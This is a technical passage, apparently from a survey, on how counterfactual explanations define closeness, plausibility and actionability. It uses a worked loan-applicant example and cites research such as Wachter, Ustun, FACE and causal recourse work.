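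Wachter and colleagues' experiment on law students shows how much the weighting matters. One student had an earlier grade average of 3.7, an entrance exam score of 48 and an above-average predicted grade. They looked for changes that would have made the prediction average. With unweighted squared distance, and race forced to be 0 or 1, the result was a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grade averages vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so the method treated a very large drop in grades as a small change. Dividing each squared change by the feature's standard deviation gave a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1. With the MAD-weighted l1 distance, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and only the exam score changed, to 32.4.

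Ustun and colleagues take more from the data. They replace each value by its percentile in the population that the model will serve. With Qₖ(v) for the share of people whose value of feature k is v or lower, one of their two cost functions is

cost = max over k of |Qₖ(eₖ) − Qₖ(xₖ)|

One measure of cost is the largest percentile shift that any feature has to make. If the lowest possible cost is 0.25, every permitted action that reverses the decision moves at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. For one set of credit models, the median person's cost rose from 0.20 to 0.39 as the researchers strengthened a training penalty that left the model with fewer features a person could act on.

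In the loan example, suppose incomes of 40, 46 and 52 are at the 30th, 44th and 58th percentiles, debts of 8, 14 and 20 are at the 22nd, 48th and 70th, and two and five years in the job are at the 28th and 90th. D then has the smallest maximum shift, 22 percentiles.

| Measure of closeness | A | B | C | D | Closest | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1, time in years | 12 | 12 | 3 | 12 | C | x |
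| l1, time in months | 12 | 12 | 36 | 12 | A, B and D tie | x |
| l1 divided by MAD | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | A | x and X |
| Largest percentile shift | 28 | 48 | 62 | 22 | D | x and X |

The other cost function, which Ustun and colleagues designed for listing a person's options, counts changes as harder near the top of a distribution. It sums log[(1 − Qₖ(eₖ)) / (1 − Qₖ(xₖ))] over the features. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile gives an absolute value of 0.69, while moving from the 50th to the 55th gives 0.11. The printed formula gives negative numbers for upward moves, so anyone implementing it has to correct the sign.

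Many other distances are in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists more than half a dozen and notes that the choice significantly affects results. Several of them require X, including the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how features vary together. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026), a formal analysis, divides possible explainers into five families, and nearly all existing ones fall into the same family. These differ mainly in how they define "closest", so it matters whether that definition depends on data.

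*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) allows weights based on the MAD or weights that developers tune, but combines them in a cosine distance. Cosine distance compares the directions of two cases, seen as arrows from zero, and ignores their lengths. If each feature's scale starts at zero, the profile (80, 40, 4) is at distance zero from the applicant's (40, 20, 2), because every value is doubled. The bank would approve the doubled profile because it scores 56.

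In *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024) regard dependence on the instance alone as a fault. They point out that minimising ordinary squared distance amounts to assuming that counterfactuals are scattered around x, regardless of where real cases lie. They propose treating the instance x and the counterfactual e as two related draws from the same population. In their simplest model, a number α between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the two are related. With an average income of 48 and α = 0.75, the likeliest counterfactual income for an applicant earning 40 would be 42, before taking the classifier's decision into account. A method based on this model favours counterfactuals that are close to typical cases as well as to the applicant.

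### Whether data can settle what counts as a small change

Using X makes a distance independent of units, but it doesn't make it a good measure of effort. Barocas and colleagues argue that the distribution of the training data cannot by itself put features on a common scale. In the loan example, the MAD equates one year in the job with 12,000 in income because applicants typically differ by about that much. That doesn't show how hard each change would be for this applicant. She may find it easy to stay in her job for three years and impossible to earn another 12,000.

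By default, Ustun and colleagues treat a one-percentile change as equally difficult for every feature. They suggest that an expert could relax this assumption by rating how difficult each feature is to change relative to a baseline. These ratings come from the expert rather than from the applicant's file, the dataset or the applicant, and the three-way division has no separate category for them.

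Closeness can also depend on U. In *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge*, Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues (2026) measure distance in the recipient's own vocabulary. The recipient divides each feature's range into words such as "low", "moderate" and "high", with gradual transitions between them. With three words, the method places the clear cases of each at 0, 0.5 and 1, and measures changes on that scale. If the applicant would call any debt from 12 to 22 "moderate", D's reduction from 20 to 14 adds nothing to the distance. Bensalem and colleagues warn that a counterfactual containing such a change can deceive people by hiding part of what they must do, so they also measure the share of changes a recipient would notice. One of the researchers, Marie-Jeanne Lesot, co-wrote the 2023 review that listed closeness as depending on x alone.

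### A classification of formulas

Because of these cases, the bottom row of the table does not hold for closeness in general. The 2023 review cites Wachter and colleagues for the l1 distance and mentions a weighted version from another paper under the same heading. But computing the MAD-weighted distance requires X, or numbers derived from X.

The bank needs to calculate the deviations only once, and can then compare any e with any x using just the numbers 12, 6 and 1. One could defend the table on these grounds, but the same reasoning would leave the data-context group empty. The bank could also train a density model once and then use it to score any profile without looking at the records again, so local density would become an instance-only criterion too.

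Formulas differ in how much of X they require. The MAD requires one number per feature, percentiles require a whole curve per feature, and a search for the most similar past applicant requires the records themselves. A bank that would never release its customers' files might be willing to publish three MADs, so an advice service should ask what the bank would release before ruling out every method that uses data.

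A stronger defence is that the two kinds of criterion make different comparisons. A weighted distance still compares e with x and uses the data only to set the scale, whereas a data-context criterion compares e with the data. The weighted distance of A is 1 whether or not any applicant has had an income of 52, a debt of 20 and two years in the job. In the law school experiment, the weighting removed the grade average of −1.6, but the formula does not rule out such values.

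On this reading, the weighted distance makes a comparison similar to those in the instance-only group, but it needs data beyond the instance, as the data-context group does. The comparison is the guide to whether a counterfactual will be realistic. To find out whether they can run the method at all, readers need to check the formula for the data it requires.

A criterion's name is a poor guide to whether it needs only the instance. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, "proximity" is the l1 distance from x and "closeness" is the average distance to the nearest training cases, the reverse of how Laugel and colleagues use the words. *Introducing User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)* (2024) measures "actionability" with an l0 count of changed features, as is done for sparsity, but counts only features the user has specified, which puts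 the criterion in the user-context group instead of the instance-only group.

Even careful surveys can overlook the data that a distance requires. Karimi and colleagues record what access each method needs, and they mark several methods as needing a dataset. But they say the method of Wachter and colleagues needs only gradients and that of Ustun and colleagues needs only full access to the model, although both methods use data to define their distances. An advice service with a copy of the bank's model but no records could not use either method as published.

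The formula used to generate counterfactuals can also differ from the one used to evaluate them. According to *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, the developers of DiCE measured proximity on normalised features during generation and on the original scale during evaluation, because the original scale is easier to interpret. If the bank did the same, using MAD weights for generation, its method would select A as the closest candidate, at a distance of 1. In the original units, A would be at a distance of 12 and C at a distance of 3, so the method would appear to have missed a much closer candidate.

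## Which criteria use other data, and how are they computed?

The nearest counterfactual may be unlike any real case, and data-context criteria are meant to prevent that. In the loan example, the nearest candidate in the original units is C, which leaves the applicant's debt at 20 and adds three years in her job. Suppose the bank has approved three people, whose income, debt and years in the job were (47, 14, 2), (60, 10, 6) and (42, 8, 3). None of them owed more than 14. Dividing each difference by the feature's deviation, as before, gives each candidate's distance from the closest of the three: 1.42 for A, 1.17 for B, 4.17 for C and 0.08 for D. A method that picks the candidate closest to an approved case would choose D, which matches the first person except for 1,000 in income.

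Laugel and colleagues warn in their 2023 review that unusual counterfactuals can be hard to understand, or even absurd. They can also do harm. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) point out in *FACE* that classifiers tend to be less reliable where there are few cases to learn from. If the applicant changes her profile to match such a case, the bank may approve her based on a poor prediction, and she may default.

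### Ranges of values

The simplest check is whether each feature, taken separately, is within its limits. Some limits require no records, such as the rule that a debt can't be negative, and others come from the data. *IMFACT* (2026), which introduces a method for time series, reports the share of time steps at which a counterfactual stays within the range of values seen in the target class. The three approved applicants had incomes from 42 to 60, debts from 8 to 14 and from two to six years in the job. D is within all three ranges, A and B are each outside one, and C is outside two.

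A range check does not test combinations of feature values. The profile (42, 14, 6) is within range on every feature and scores 52, but its distance from the nearest approved case is 2.17, greater than the distance for A or B.

### Density around the counterfactual

A density estimate deals with combinations by measuring how crowded the data are around a profile. The kernel density estimate is a common choice:

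p̂(e) = Σ αᵢ k(e, xᵢ)

Each past case xᵢ has a weight αᵢ and adds a contribution k(e, xᵢ), which shrinks as e moves away from xᵢ. With a Gaussian kernel, the contribution is proportional to exp(−r²/2h²), where r is the straight-line distance between e and xᵢ, and h is the bandwidth. A larger h makes the contribution fade more slowly with distance. With scaled features and h = 1, the average contribution from the three approved cases is 0.45 for D and 0.37 for B. B scores nearly as high as D because it is fairly close to two approved cases, while D is very close to one. With h = 3, even C reaches 0.63, against 0.75 for D, so how unusual C appears depends on the bandwidth.

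Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, turn density into a hard constraint:

minimise d(x, e), subject to f(e) = y′ and p̂(e) ≥ δ

Here y′ is the target class, p̂ is the density estimated from cases of that class, and δ is the lowest density that counts as plausible. This problem is difficult to solve with a Gaussian kernel estimate, because the region that meets the threshold can have almost any shape. Artelt and Hammer therefore fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the density as a sum of a few bell-shaped components, and replace the sum with its largest component at each point. The profiles where a given component is at least δ form an ellipsoid around its centre. The method finds the nearest valid profile inside each ellipsoid and keeps the closest one. A solver can do this efficiently for linear classifiers and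 decision trees.

The highest cloud is never higher than the sum, so any profile that passes also has a density of at least δ under the full mixture. The approximation can err only by excluding a profile that reaches δ because several clouds overlap there.

They tested the constraint on five datasets, each with a softmax regression (a linear classifier) and a decision tree, and set δ to the median density of the training cases in the target class. The constraint raised the density every time, but it also moved the counterfactuals much further from the instance. On the Iris flower data with softmax regression, the median log-density rose from −34.55 to −0.75 and the median distance from 1.80 to 4.06. On the wine data with a decision tree, the distance rose from 3.92 to 66.92. The trade-off was worst on the house price data with softmax regression, where the distance nearly doubled, from 5.0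 to 9.54, while the log-density rose only from −39.51 to −38.12.

Some of that cost comes from the high threshold. If δ is the median density of the target class, about half of the real members of that class fall below it. With h = 1, the median kernel value of the three approved applicants is 0.446, which D just passes. The applicant at (60, 10, 6) has a value of 0.33, so she counts as implausible, even though the bank gave her a loan and her score of 74 is the highest of the three.

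Artelt and Hammer also prove that, under the density constraint, the counterfactual is the same for every classifier that never makes a mistake. Such a classifier approves every profile that occurs among the approved cases, so the constraint already guarantees validity. A weaker version of the theorem requires only that the classifier be right at the instance and at the nearest sufficiently dense point of each other class. In the experiments on handwritten digits, the unconstrained counterfactuals of the two classifiers differed and mostly still looked like the original digit. The constrained ones looked like the target digit and were more or less identical for both classifiers. An applicant might welcome that stability, but a developer trying to find out what is wrong with one of the two classifiers would learn little from such counterfactuals.

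### Density relative to the neighbours

A single threshold treats every region alike, although wealthy applicants may be few and scattered while ordinary ones are many and similar. The local outlier factor, or LOF, compares the density around a profile with the density around its neighbours. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, set out the steps:

1. Find the k cases nearest to e.
2. For each such case z, take the distance from e to z or the distance from z to its own k-th neighbour, whichever is larger. This is the reachability distance.
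3. Average these distances and take the inverse, which gives the local density of e.
4. Divide the local density of each neighbour by that of e, and average the results.

A value near 1 means that the data around e is about as dense as the data around its neighbours, and a much larger value marks an outlier. With k = 1, the first approved applicant is 2.42 from her nearest neighbour among the three. D, A and B are all closer than that to an approved case, so the larger distance applies and each gets exactly 1. C is 4.17 from the third applicant, whose own nearest neighbour is 2.42 away, so its LOF is 4.17/2.42 = 1.72. A profile of (66, 10, 10) is further than C from the nearest approved case, at 4.5, but its LOF is 1 because that case, the applicant at (60, 10, 6), is 4.83 from her own nearest neighbour.

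| Measure against the approved cases | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features within the observed range | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Distance to the nearest case | 1.42 | 1.17 | 4.17 | 0.08 |
| Average distance to all three | 3.86 | 2.92 | 4.36 | 2.75 |
| Kernel value, h = 1 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Kernel value, h = 3 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| LOF, k = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.72 | 1.00 |

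All of these measures rank C last and D first or tied for first. The size of the gap varies by measure, which matters when a method weighs plausibility against something else.

*DACE* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2020) combines LOF with the Mahalanobis distance in its objective function. The Mahalanobis distance penalises changes that go against the usual correlations, such as a rise in income with a fall in experience, and the LOF term penalises changes that produce an outlier. A mixed-integer linear solver finds the action that minimises this function.

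Later work often reduces LOF to a yes or no. *ACE* (2025) gives an infinite penalty to outliers, typically points with a LOF above 1.5, so it would discard C and treat the other three alike. *CONFEX* (2025) records +1 for a counterfactual consistent with the data and −1 for an implausible one. *ExDBSCAN* (2026), which explains why a clustering algorithm put a point in a particular cluster, also gives 1.5 as the usual threshold and recommends considering LOF alongside closeness to the instance.

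Distances between cases become less informative as the number of features grows. Artelt and Hammer compressed the digit images to 40 components before estimating densities, and left high-dimensional data to future work. Markou and colleagues compute LOF on a compressed version of the data for the same reason. Taken literally, their definition takes neighbours from the generated counterfactuals, not from real people. Counterfactuals crowded together in a region with no real people would then score close to 1.

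### Nearness to real cases and reconstruction error

A method can also measure nearness directly, without estimating density. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses the average distance to the q nearest training cases. The choice of q matters as much as the bandwidth did. With q = 1, D is 14 times as close to the approved cases as B, but with q = 3 it is only 6% closer.

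For images, where distances between pixels mean little, many researchers use an autoencoder. This is a neural network that compresses a case into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. A network trained on real cases learns to rebuild familiar ones well, so a large reconstruction error suggests that a counterfactual is unlike the training data. A method can add that error to its penalty:

γ · ‖e − AE(e)‖²

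AE(e) is the rebuilt case and γ sets the weight. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) measures plausibility this way, using a denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore cases from noisy copies.

Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, show why a counterfactual should resemble the class it moves into as well as the data as a whole. Suppose a model values a house below £500,000, and adding bedrooms without adding floor area raises the valuation above that price. The altered house is still close to the houses in the data, since only one feature has changed, but it doesn't resemble the expensive ones, which also have more floor space.

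They therefore add a term that pulls the counterfactual towards a prototype of the new class, which is the average of the class's nearest members after an autoencoder has compressed them. Without an autoencoder, a real case can serve as the prototype. For the loan applicant, that could be the nearest approved person, (47, 14, 2). If she moves straight towards this profile, she reaches a score of 40 at about (46.5, 14.5, 2), very close to D.

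To measure the result, they train one autoencoder on the target class and another on the original class, and compare the errors:

IM1 = ‖e − AE_target(e)‖² / (‖e − AE_original(e)‖² + ε)

The small ε prevents division by zero. A value below 1 means the target-class autoencoder rebuilds e better. Candidate A has a debt of 20, more than any approved applicant owed. Suppose the autoencoder for approved cases rebuilds the debt as 14 and the one for refused cases as 17. In scaled units the errors are 1 and 0.5, so IM1 is 1²/0.5² = 4, and A looks far more like a refused applicant than an approved one.

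Van Looveren and Klaise generated 1,500 counterfactuals of handwritten digits with each version of their penalty. The average IM1 was 1.56 with only the prediction and distance terms, 1.36 with the reconstruction error added and 1.16 with the prototype added instead. The prototype also cut the average search time from 13.1 seconds to 3.1. An average IM1 of 1.16 is still above 1, so by this measure even the counterfactuals made with the prototype were on average no closer to the new digit than to the old one. IM1 fell further on data about breast tumours, from 2.07 to 0.94. In both experiments the most plausible counterfactuals were less sparse. Van Looveren and Klaise find this reasonable for the tumours, because if the largest radius of the cell nuclei goes up, the average radius should usually go up too.

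A second score, IM2, compares the reconstruction from the target-class autoencoder with the reconstruction from an autoencoder trained on all classes. Lower is again better. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) found that IM2 can give an almost completely black image a better score than a proper image of the digit eight, so a method could improve its score by erasing the input. The paper recommends reporting several measures together. *Unifying VXAI* adds that autoencoders can be sensitive to small perturbations, which makes such scores less consistent.

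### Density along the whole path

A counterfactual in a dense region of the data can still be out of reach. Poyiadzi and colleagues draw an instance with four possible counterfactuals around it. Two lie where there are hardly any data, and two lie in dense regions. Poyiadzi and colleagues prefer the only one in a dense region that a continuous band of similar cases connects to the instance, even though the other one in a dense region is closer. Their example is a low-skilled mortgage applicant who is told to double her salary. Many people earn that much, but she may have to improve her skills first.

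Their method, FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations), looks for such a band in four steps:

1. Treat every case in the dataset as a point, and connect any two that are within a distance ε of each other.
2. Give each connection a length that depends on the distance and on the density halfway along it: w = −log p̂(midpoint) · distance.
3. Choose as possible targets the cases that the classifier puts in the new class with enough confidence and that have enough density around them.
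4. Find the shortest route from the instance to any target, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard procedure for networks.

Because of the logarithm, a step through a region with a density of 0.5 counts as 0.69 times its distance, while one through a region with a density of 0.05 counts as 3 times its distance. FACE will therefore choose a path more than four times as long if it stays among similar cases. The algorithm assumes that density estimates lie between 0 and 1, but they can exceed 1. That would make some lengths negative, which Dijkstra's algorithm can't handle.

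The loan applicant at (40, 20, 2) is 1.58 from the nearest approved case, (47, 14, 2). If ε is 1, the two are not connected and FACE returns nothing. Suppose the records also contain a refused applicant at (44, 17, 2), who is 0.83 from the loan applicant and 0.75 from the approved case. Both distances are below ε, so FACE can connect the two through this record and returns (47, 14, 2). Its result therefore depends on refused cases as well as approved ones. FACE would never return D, because it returns only cases in the dataset.

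The method is sensitive to the choice of ε. On an artificial dataset, Poyiadzi and colleagues began with strict settings and relaxed them until a path appeared. In one series, they found no counterfactual with ε = 0.25 and two neighbours per point, a good one with 0.35 and four neighbours, and a bad one with 0.80 and ten. Their only other test turned images of a zero into an eight through a series of intermediate digits. They left for future work whether the suggested paths match how things really change. This question is important for loans, because the points on a path are different people at one moment, and nobody in the records may ever have moved from one profile to the next.

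FACE can also require a lot of memory. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) notes that a widely used implementation needs memory that grows with the square of the number of cases, and so used only a sample of the data. With 100,000 past applicants, the table of connections would have ten billion entries. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) starts from a known counterfactual and builds a graph only in its direction. It also checks the density at several places along each step, requiring either every value or only the average to reach a threshold. FACE checks only the midpoint, so it can miss a gap elsewhere. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) adds up the negative log-likelihood, a measure of how unlikely each position is, continuously along the path.

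### A connection to a known case

Like the previous criteria, justification takes into account where the data are, but it also considers what the classifier does between data points. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) wanted to separate counterfactuals that reflect something the classifier learned from those produced by its extrapolation into areas where it had no data.

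Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a more complicated model. By accident, the new model approves a small pocket of profiles around (40, 19, 2), although it refuses everyone nearby and no past applicant was in that pocket. The nearest counterfactual would be for the applicant to repay 1,000 of her debt. It is valid, close and sparse, but it depends on a quirk of the model.

A counterfactual e is justified if a continuous path, along which the prediction never changes, connects it to a training case a that the classifier correctly assigns to the same class. No method can check every point on a path, so Laugel and colleagues replace it with a chain of points e₀, e₁, …, e_N that starts at e and ends at a, with consecutive points less than ε apart. The classifier must assign every point in the chain to the same class as e. The criterion does not depend on density, since the chain can pass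 through regions that contain no data.

Their first test measures how often unjustified counterfactuals occur near an instance x. It draws a ball around x that just reaches the nearest correctly classified training case of the other class, and fills it with random points. It then groups the points that the classifier puts in the other class, linking any that are within ε of each other. If a group contains a training case, its points are justified. If not, the test widens the search to see whether the group connects to a training case further out.

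They ran this test on four datasets with random forests of 200 trees, and also used a support vector classifier for Boston house prices. Between 29% and 81% of the instances had at least one unjustified counterfactual in their neighbourhood. The highest figure was for data on reoffending, where on average 27% of the counterfactual points in the ball were unjustified. For the house prices, 63% of instances had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby with the random forest but only 29% with the support vector classifier, so the risk depends heavily on the model.

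The second test ran three existing methods on instances for which more than a quarter of those points were unjustified. The share of justified counterfactuals was lowest on the Iris data, at 63% for two methods, including the researchers' own Growing Spheres, and 70% for the third. It was at least 94% on the reoffending data, although the first test had found the greatest risk there. A search may miss unjustified pockets even when they are common near an instance. Since the second test used only high-risk instances, the failure rate among all instances is presumably lower.

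Some classifiers can't have this problem, and Laugel and colleagues give logistic regression as an example. The invented bank's original formula can't have it either, because if two profiles both score at least 40, so does every profile on the straight line between them. All four candidates are therefore justified. So is (0, 0, 10), which scores 40 but describes someone who has worked for ten years without pay, so justification can rule out artifacts of the model but doesn't guarantee a believable profile.

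Whether to hide an unjustified counterfactual depends on what the explanation is for. The applicant has no use for the pocket at (40, 19, 2), which might disappear when the bank retrains its model. A developer looking for faults would want to see it first.

### Three kinds of plausibility, and the data they need

Karimi and colleagues divide plausibility constraints into three kinds. Domain consistency keeps each feature within its allowed values. Density consistency keeps the counterfactual in a likely region. Prototypical consistency requires the counterfactual to be a case from the dataset or close to a typical one.

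| Mechanism | Kind of plausibility | What it needs from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | domain | two limits for each feature, sometimes known without data |
| Density threshold | density | a density model fitted to the records |
| LOF | density | the records, or the part near the counterfactual |
| Reconstruction error | density | a trained autoencoder, and one per class for IM1 |
| Class prototype | prototypical | compressed or original cases of the target class |
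| FACE | prototypical | all the records, including refused cases, and a density estimate |
| Justification | none of the three | correctly classified training cases and many queries to the classifier |

FACE doesn't fit neatly into these categories. Karimi and colleagues cite it under prototypical consistency because it returns a real case, but it chooses that case by the density of the data along the path to it. Justification doesn't fit any of the categories, since it depends on the classifier's decision regions as well as on the data.

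The same label can also refer to different measurements. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark, scores the plausibility of every method by the log-likelihood under one neural density model, so higher is better. For distance to neighbours, lower is better, and LOF is best near 1. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* includes an "oracle score", which checks whether two independently trained classifiers agree on the new class, without measuring density.

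A method tends to do well on the measure it was built to optimise. Markou and colleagues use LOF both in training and as a metric, so a good LOF score is weak evidence that their counterfactuals are realistic. Artelt and Hammer took more care by constraining the counterfactuals with one density estimate and scoring them with another, though both estimates came from the same training data. *ElliCE* (2026) reports that its own method had worse LOF scores than PROPLACE, a method designed for plausibility, but was more robust.

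### When the data are few, biased or private

Methods that return real cases are the most limited by a small dataset. Artelt and Hammer call this a major drawback of FACE in sparsely populated data. In the loan example, FACE can return only the profiles of the three approved applicants, however many others the bank would accept. Autoencoders are not an easy alternative, because a good one is hard to train on very little data. A range check still works with a handful of records, but one more applicant may move its limits considerably.

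Biased records are harder to notice. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) warns that support in the data is "not a perfect stand-in for legitimacy", since some meaningful cases are rare and historical data may contain few members of some groups. Suppose that before the bank adopted its formula, its loan officers turned away anyone with a debt above 15. No such person is among the approved cases, so A and C look implausible because of the old policy, even though the formula approves both.

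Relabelling can help with this. Van Looveren and Klaise sort the data by the classifier's predictions instead of the original outcomes. If the officers had refused someone at (54, 19, 2), the formula would give that person 43 and the case would count as approved. A's distance to the nearest approved case would then fall from 1.42 to 0.33. But relabelling can't add people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

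Privacy limits who can use these criteria and what the results may reveal. Laugel and colleagues concluded in 2019 that using the training cases seems necessary for now, although outsiders often can't get them. The bank might release a fitted density model instead, just as it might publish its three deviations. With three features, each cloud of a Gaussian mixture takes only ten numbers: three for its centre, six for its shape and one for its weight. If the bank runs FACE itself, it would give a stranger a real customer's data, because the counterfactual (47, 14, 2) is that customer's income, debt and employment history.

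## Which criteria use information about the person, and how are they computed?

Candidate D did at least as well as the others on every comparison with approved applicants, but it requires the loan applicant to earn 6 more and owe 6 less. If her employer has frozen pay, D is no use to her, and the bank's records would not show this. User-context criteria cover such facts. Actionability concerns which changes she can make, causality concerns what else would change if she made them, and personalisation concerns how well an explanation fits her knowledge and preferences.

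In their survey, Karimi and colleagues show that a counterfactual can be plausible without being actionable. In their example, a PhD student from the Middle East is refused a US visa to attend a conference. A counterfactual with a different birthplace is plausible, because students from other countries with similar academic records may well get a visa, but the student can't change their birthplace. A counterfactual can also be actionable but implausible, since a person may be able to take steps that lead to a very unusual profile, which the model can't classify with confidence.

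### Searching only the permitted actions

Ustun and colleagues describe each option as an action a, which is a list of amounts to add to the features. They look for the cheapest action that works:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of actions open to someone with profile x. None of these actions can change an immutable feature. A conditionally immutable feature can change from some values but not from others. For example, someone without a doctorate can earn one, but someone who has one can't lose it.

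To search this set, the method gives each changeable feature a grid of permitted amounts of change. A solver then picks one amount per feature so that the amounts, multiplied by the classifier's weights, make up the shortfall in the score at the lowest total cost. This is an integer program, for which good solvers exist. In the paper's experiments, the solver took less than 0.1 seconds to return either the lowest-cost action or a proof that no permitted action works.

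The proof depends on the limits set in A(x). If features have no limits, a linear classifier with a single changeable feature gives everyone recourse in theory, because a large enough change in that feature outweighs all the others. If the limits are too tight, the solver may report that a person has no options when she has some. Ustun and colleagues recommend setting loose limits and using the cost to identify unrealistic changes, such as a rise in income from $50,000 to $1 million.

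The same solver can produce a list of options, called a flipset. After finding the lowest-cost action, the method forbids that combination of features and solves the problem again. The loan applicant has three features, which give seven combinations. With costs measured in median absolute deviations (MADs), as before, and changes limited to whole numbers, the list starts with A. The second entry is nearly the same plan, an income rise of 11 with a debt cut of 1. B comes fifth and C last, so a bank that printed only the first four entries would show her no option that leaves her income unchanged.

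Permitted actions can also reveal problems with a model. Ustun and colleagues audited classifiers trained on the credit card records of 30,000 people and found that some left part of the population without recourse. They traced this to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. A developer could replace it with one that records only recent defaults, so that its value can change over time. In another experiment, the researchers excluded everyone under 35 from the training data. The median young adult then had to move some feature by at least 66 percentiles to get approved, compared with 14 under a model trained on all ages.

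### Three kinds of feature

Adding a to x means that a feature changes only if the person changes it directly. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that some features change only as a result of something else. They therefore distinguish three kinds:

- **Actionable:** the person can change the feature directly, as with a bank balance.
- **Mutable but not actionable:** the feature can change, but only through other features. A credit score may rise when somebody's salary or savings do.
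- **Immutable:** the feature can't change at all, as with race.

A method that treated an applicant's credit score as immutable would miss every action that works by improving it, but treating the score as actionable might produce a recommendation to raise it by 50 points with no explanation of how.

The three kinds of feature lead to different constraints. For a credit score, the method only has to forbid acting on it directly. For an immutable feature, the method also has to forbid acting on anything that influences it in the causal model, since the model would otherwise predict a change in the feature that can't happen.

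An actionable feature may be changeable only under certain conditions. These can depend on its current value (age can only rise) or on the current value of another feature (someone on a temporary visa can't apply for credit). They can also depend on values after the action. For example, a patient can have heart surgery only once medication has brought her blood pressure under control. A developer can write all of these conditions as logical constraints. For the loan applicant, a useful constraint might be that her income can rise by more than 5 only if her years in the job drop to zero. That would exclude A and D, because both raise her income by more than 5 while leaving her years in the job at two.

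### Changes that cause other changes

Karimi and colleagues predict the indirect effects of an action with a causal model, which consists of a graph of which features influence which others and an equation for each feature. They treat an action as an intervention that sets one or more features to new values. The equations then determine the values of the other features. The prediction takes three steps.

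1. **Abduction:** work out the part of each feature that its causes do not explain for this person.
2. **Action:** replace the equation of each feature she acts on with its new value.
3. **Prediction:** recompute the features that depend on it, keeping the unexplained parts from the first step.

For a feature i that she does not act on, the result is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + fᵢ(new values of its causes) − fᵢ(old values of its causes)

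Suppose each further year in the job also raises the applicant's income by 1. Of her income of 40, 2 then comes from her two years in the job and 38 from everything else. If she stays another t years, her income rises by t and her score by 4t + t = 5t. She needs 12 more points, so 2.4 years are enough. She ends up at (42.4, 20, 4.4), which scores 42.4 − 20 + 17.6 = 40.

If she waits three years, as candidate C requires, her raises bring her to (43, 20, 5) and a score of 43, so she gets the loan but has waited about seven months longer than necessary. She would reach C itself only if she turned down every raise.

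A method that minimises distance would still choose C. In the original units, C is at a distance of 3, while the profile after 2.4 years is at 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8. The extra 2.4 in income takes her no effort, but a distance counts it like any other change. Karimi and colleagues therefore count only changes to the features a person acts on.

Their own example works the same way. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, and the bank approves the application if the salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. The nearest counterfactual has a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough for approval (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000). When each change is divided by the feature's range, the raise is about half as large as the $5,000 increase in the balance.

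They also tried the method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom the model classified as a risk, the ordinary method's recommendation was to wait six years. The causal method's recommendation was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which took 42% less effort by their measure. Across 50 such people, actions taken from ordinary counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than causal ones with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree.

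The lower cost of the causal actions was expected, because Karimi and colleagues prove that the lowest-cost intervention never has a higher cost than a working action derived from a counterfactual, as long as the causal model is right. The experiment's only new result is the size of the difference, which depends on the cost function and on equations they fitted to the data by linear regression.

An action taken from a counterfactual can also fail. Changing only the features that differ between the original profile and the counterfactual has been proved to lead, in general, to exactly the intended profile only if those features influence no others. For example, a team might move a rice paddy uphill to increase the yield, but the higher field is also colder, so the predicted yield may not improve at all.

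Someone must also decide whether each action adds to the effect of a feature's existing causes or replaces it. If the applicant borrows money from her family, her bank balance rises but her saving habits stay the same, so the usual equation for her balance should still apply, with the borrowed money added. Setting the balance to a fixed value would override that equation. Other actions, such as taking a better-paid job, change several features at once. Karimi and colleagues leave these to later work, which is a considerable gap because a new job is one of the most obvious ways to act on candidate A.

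### When several causal graphs fit the data

To recommend a wait of 2.4 years, the bank has to know that staying in a job raises income. Its records may show that people with more years in their jobs earn more, but the same data could arise because well-paid people have less reason to leave. If that is the explanation, waiting 2.4 years takes the applicant to (40, 20, 4.4), with a score of 37.6, and the bank refuses her again.

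*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) looks for actions that work despite this uncertainty. It starts from a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences in the data but differ in the direction of some influences. For each graph, it fits equations and predicts what an action would do. One of its two methods returns the action that requires the least effort among those that work under every graph. The other gives each graph a weight and accepts an action if the graphs under which it works make up a required share of the total weight.

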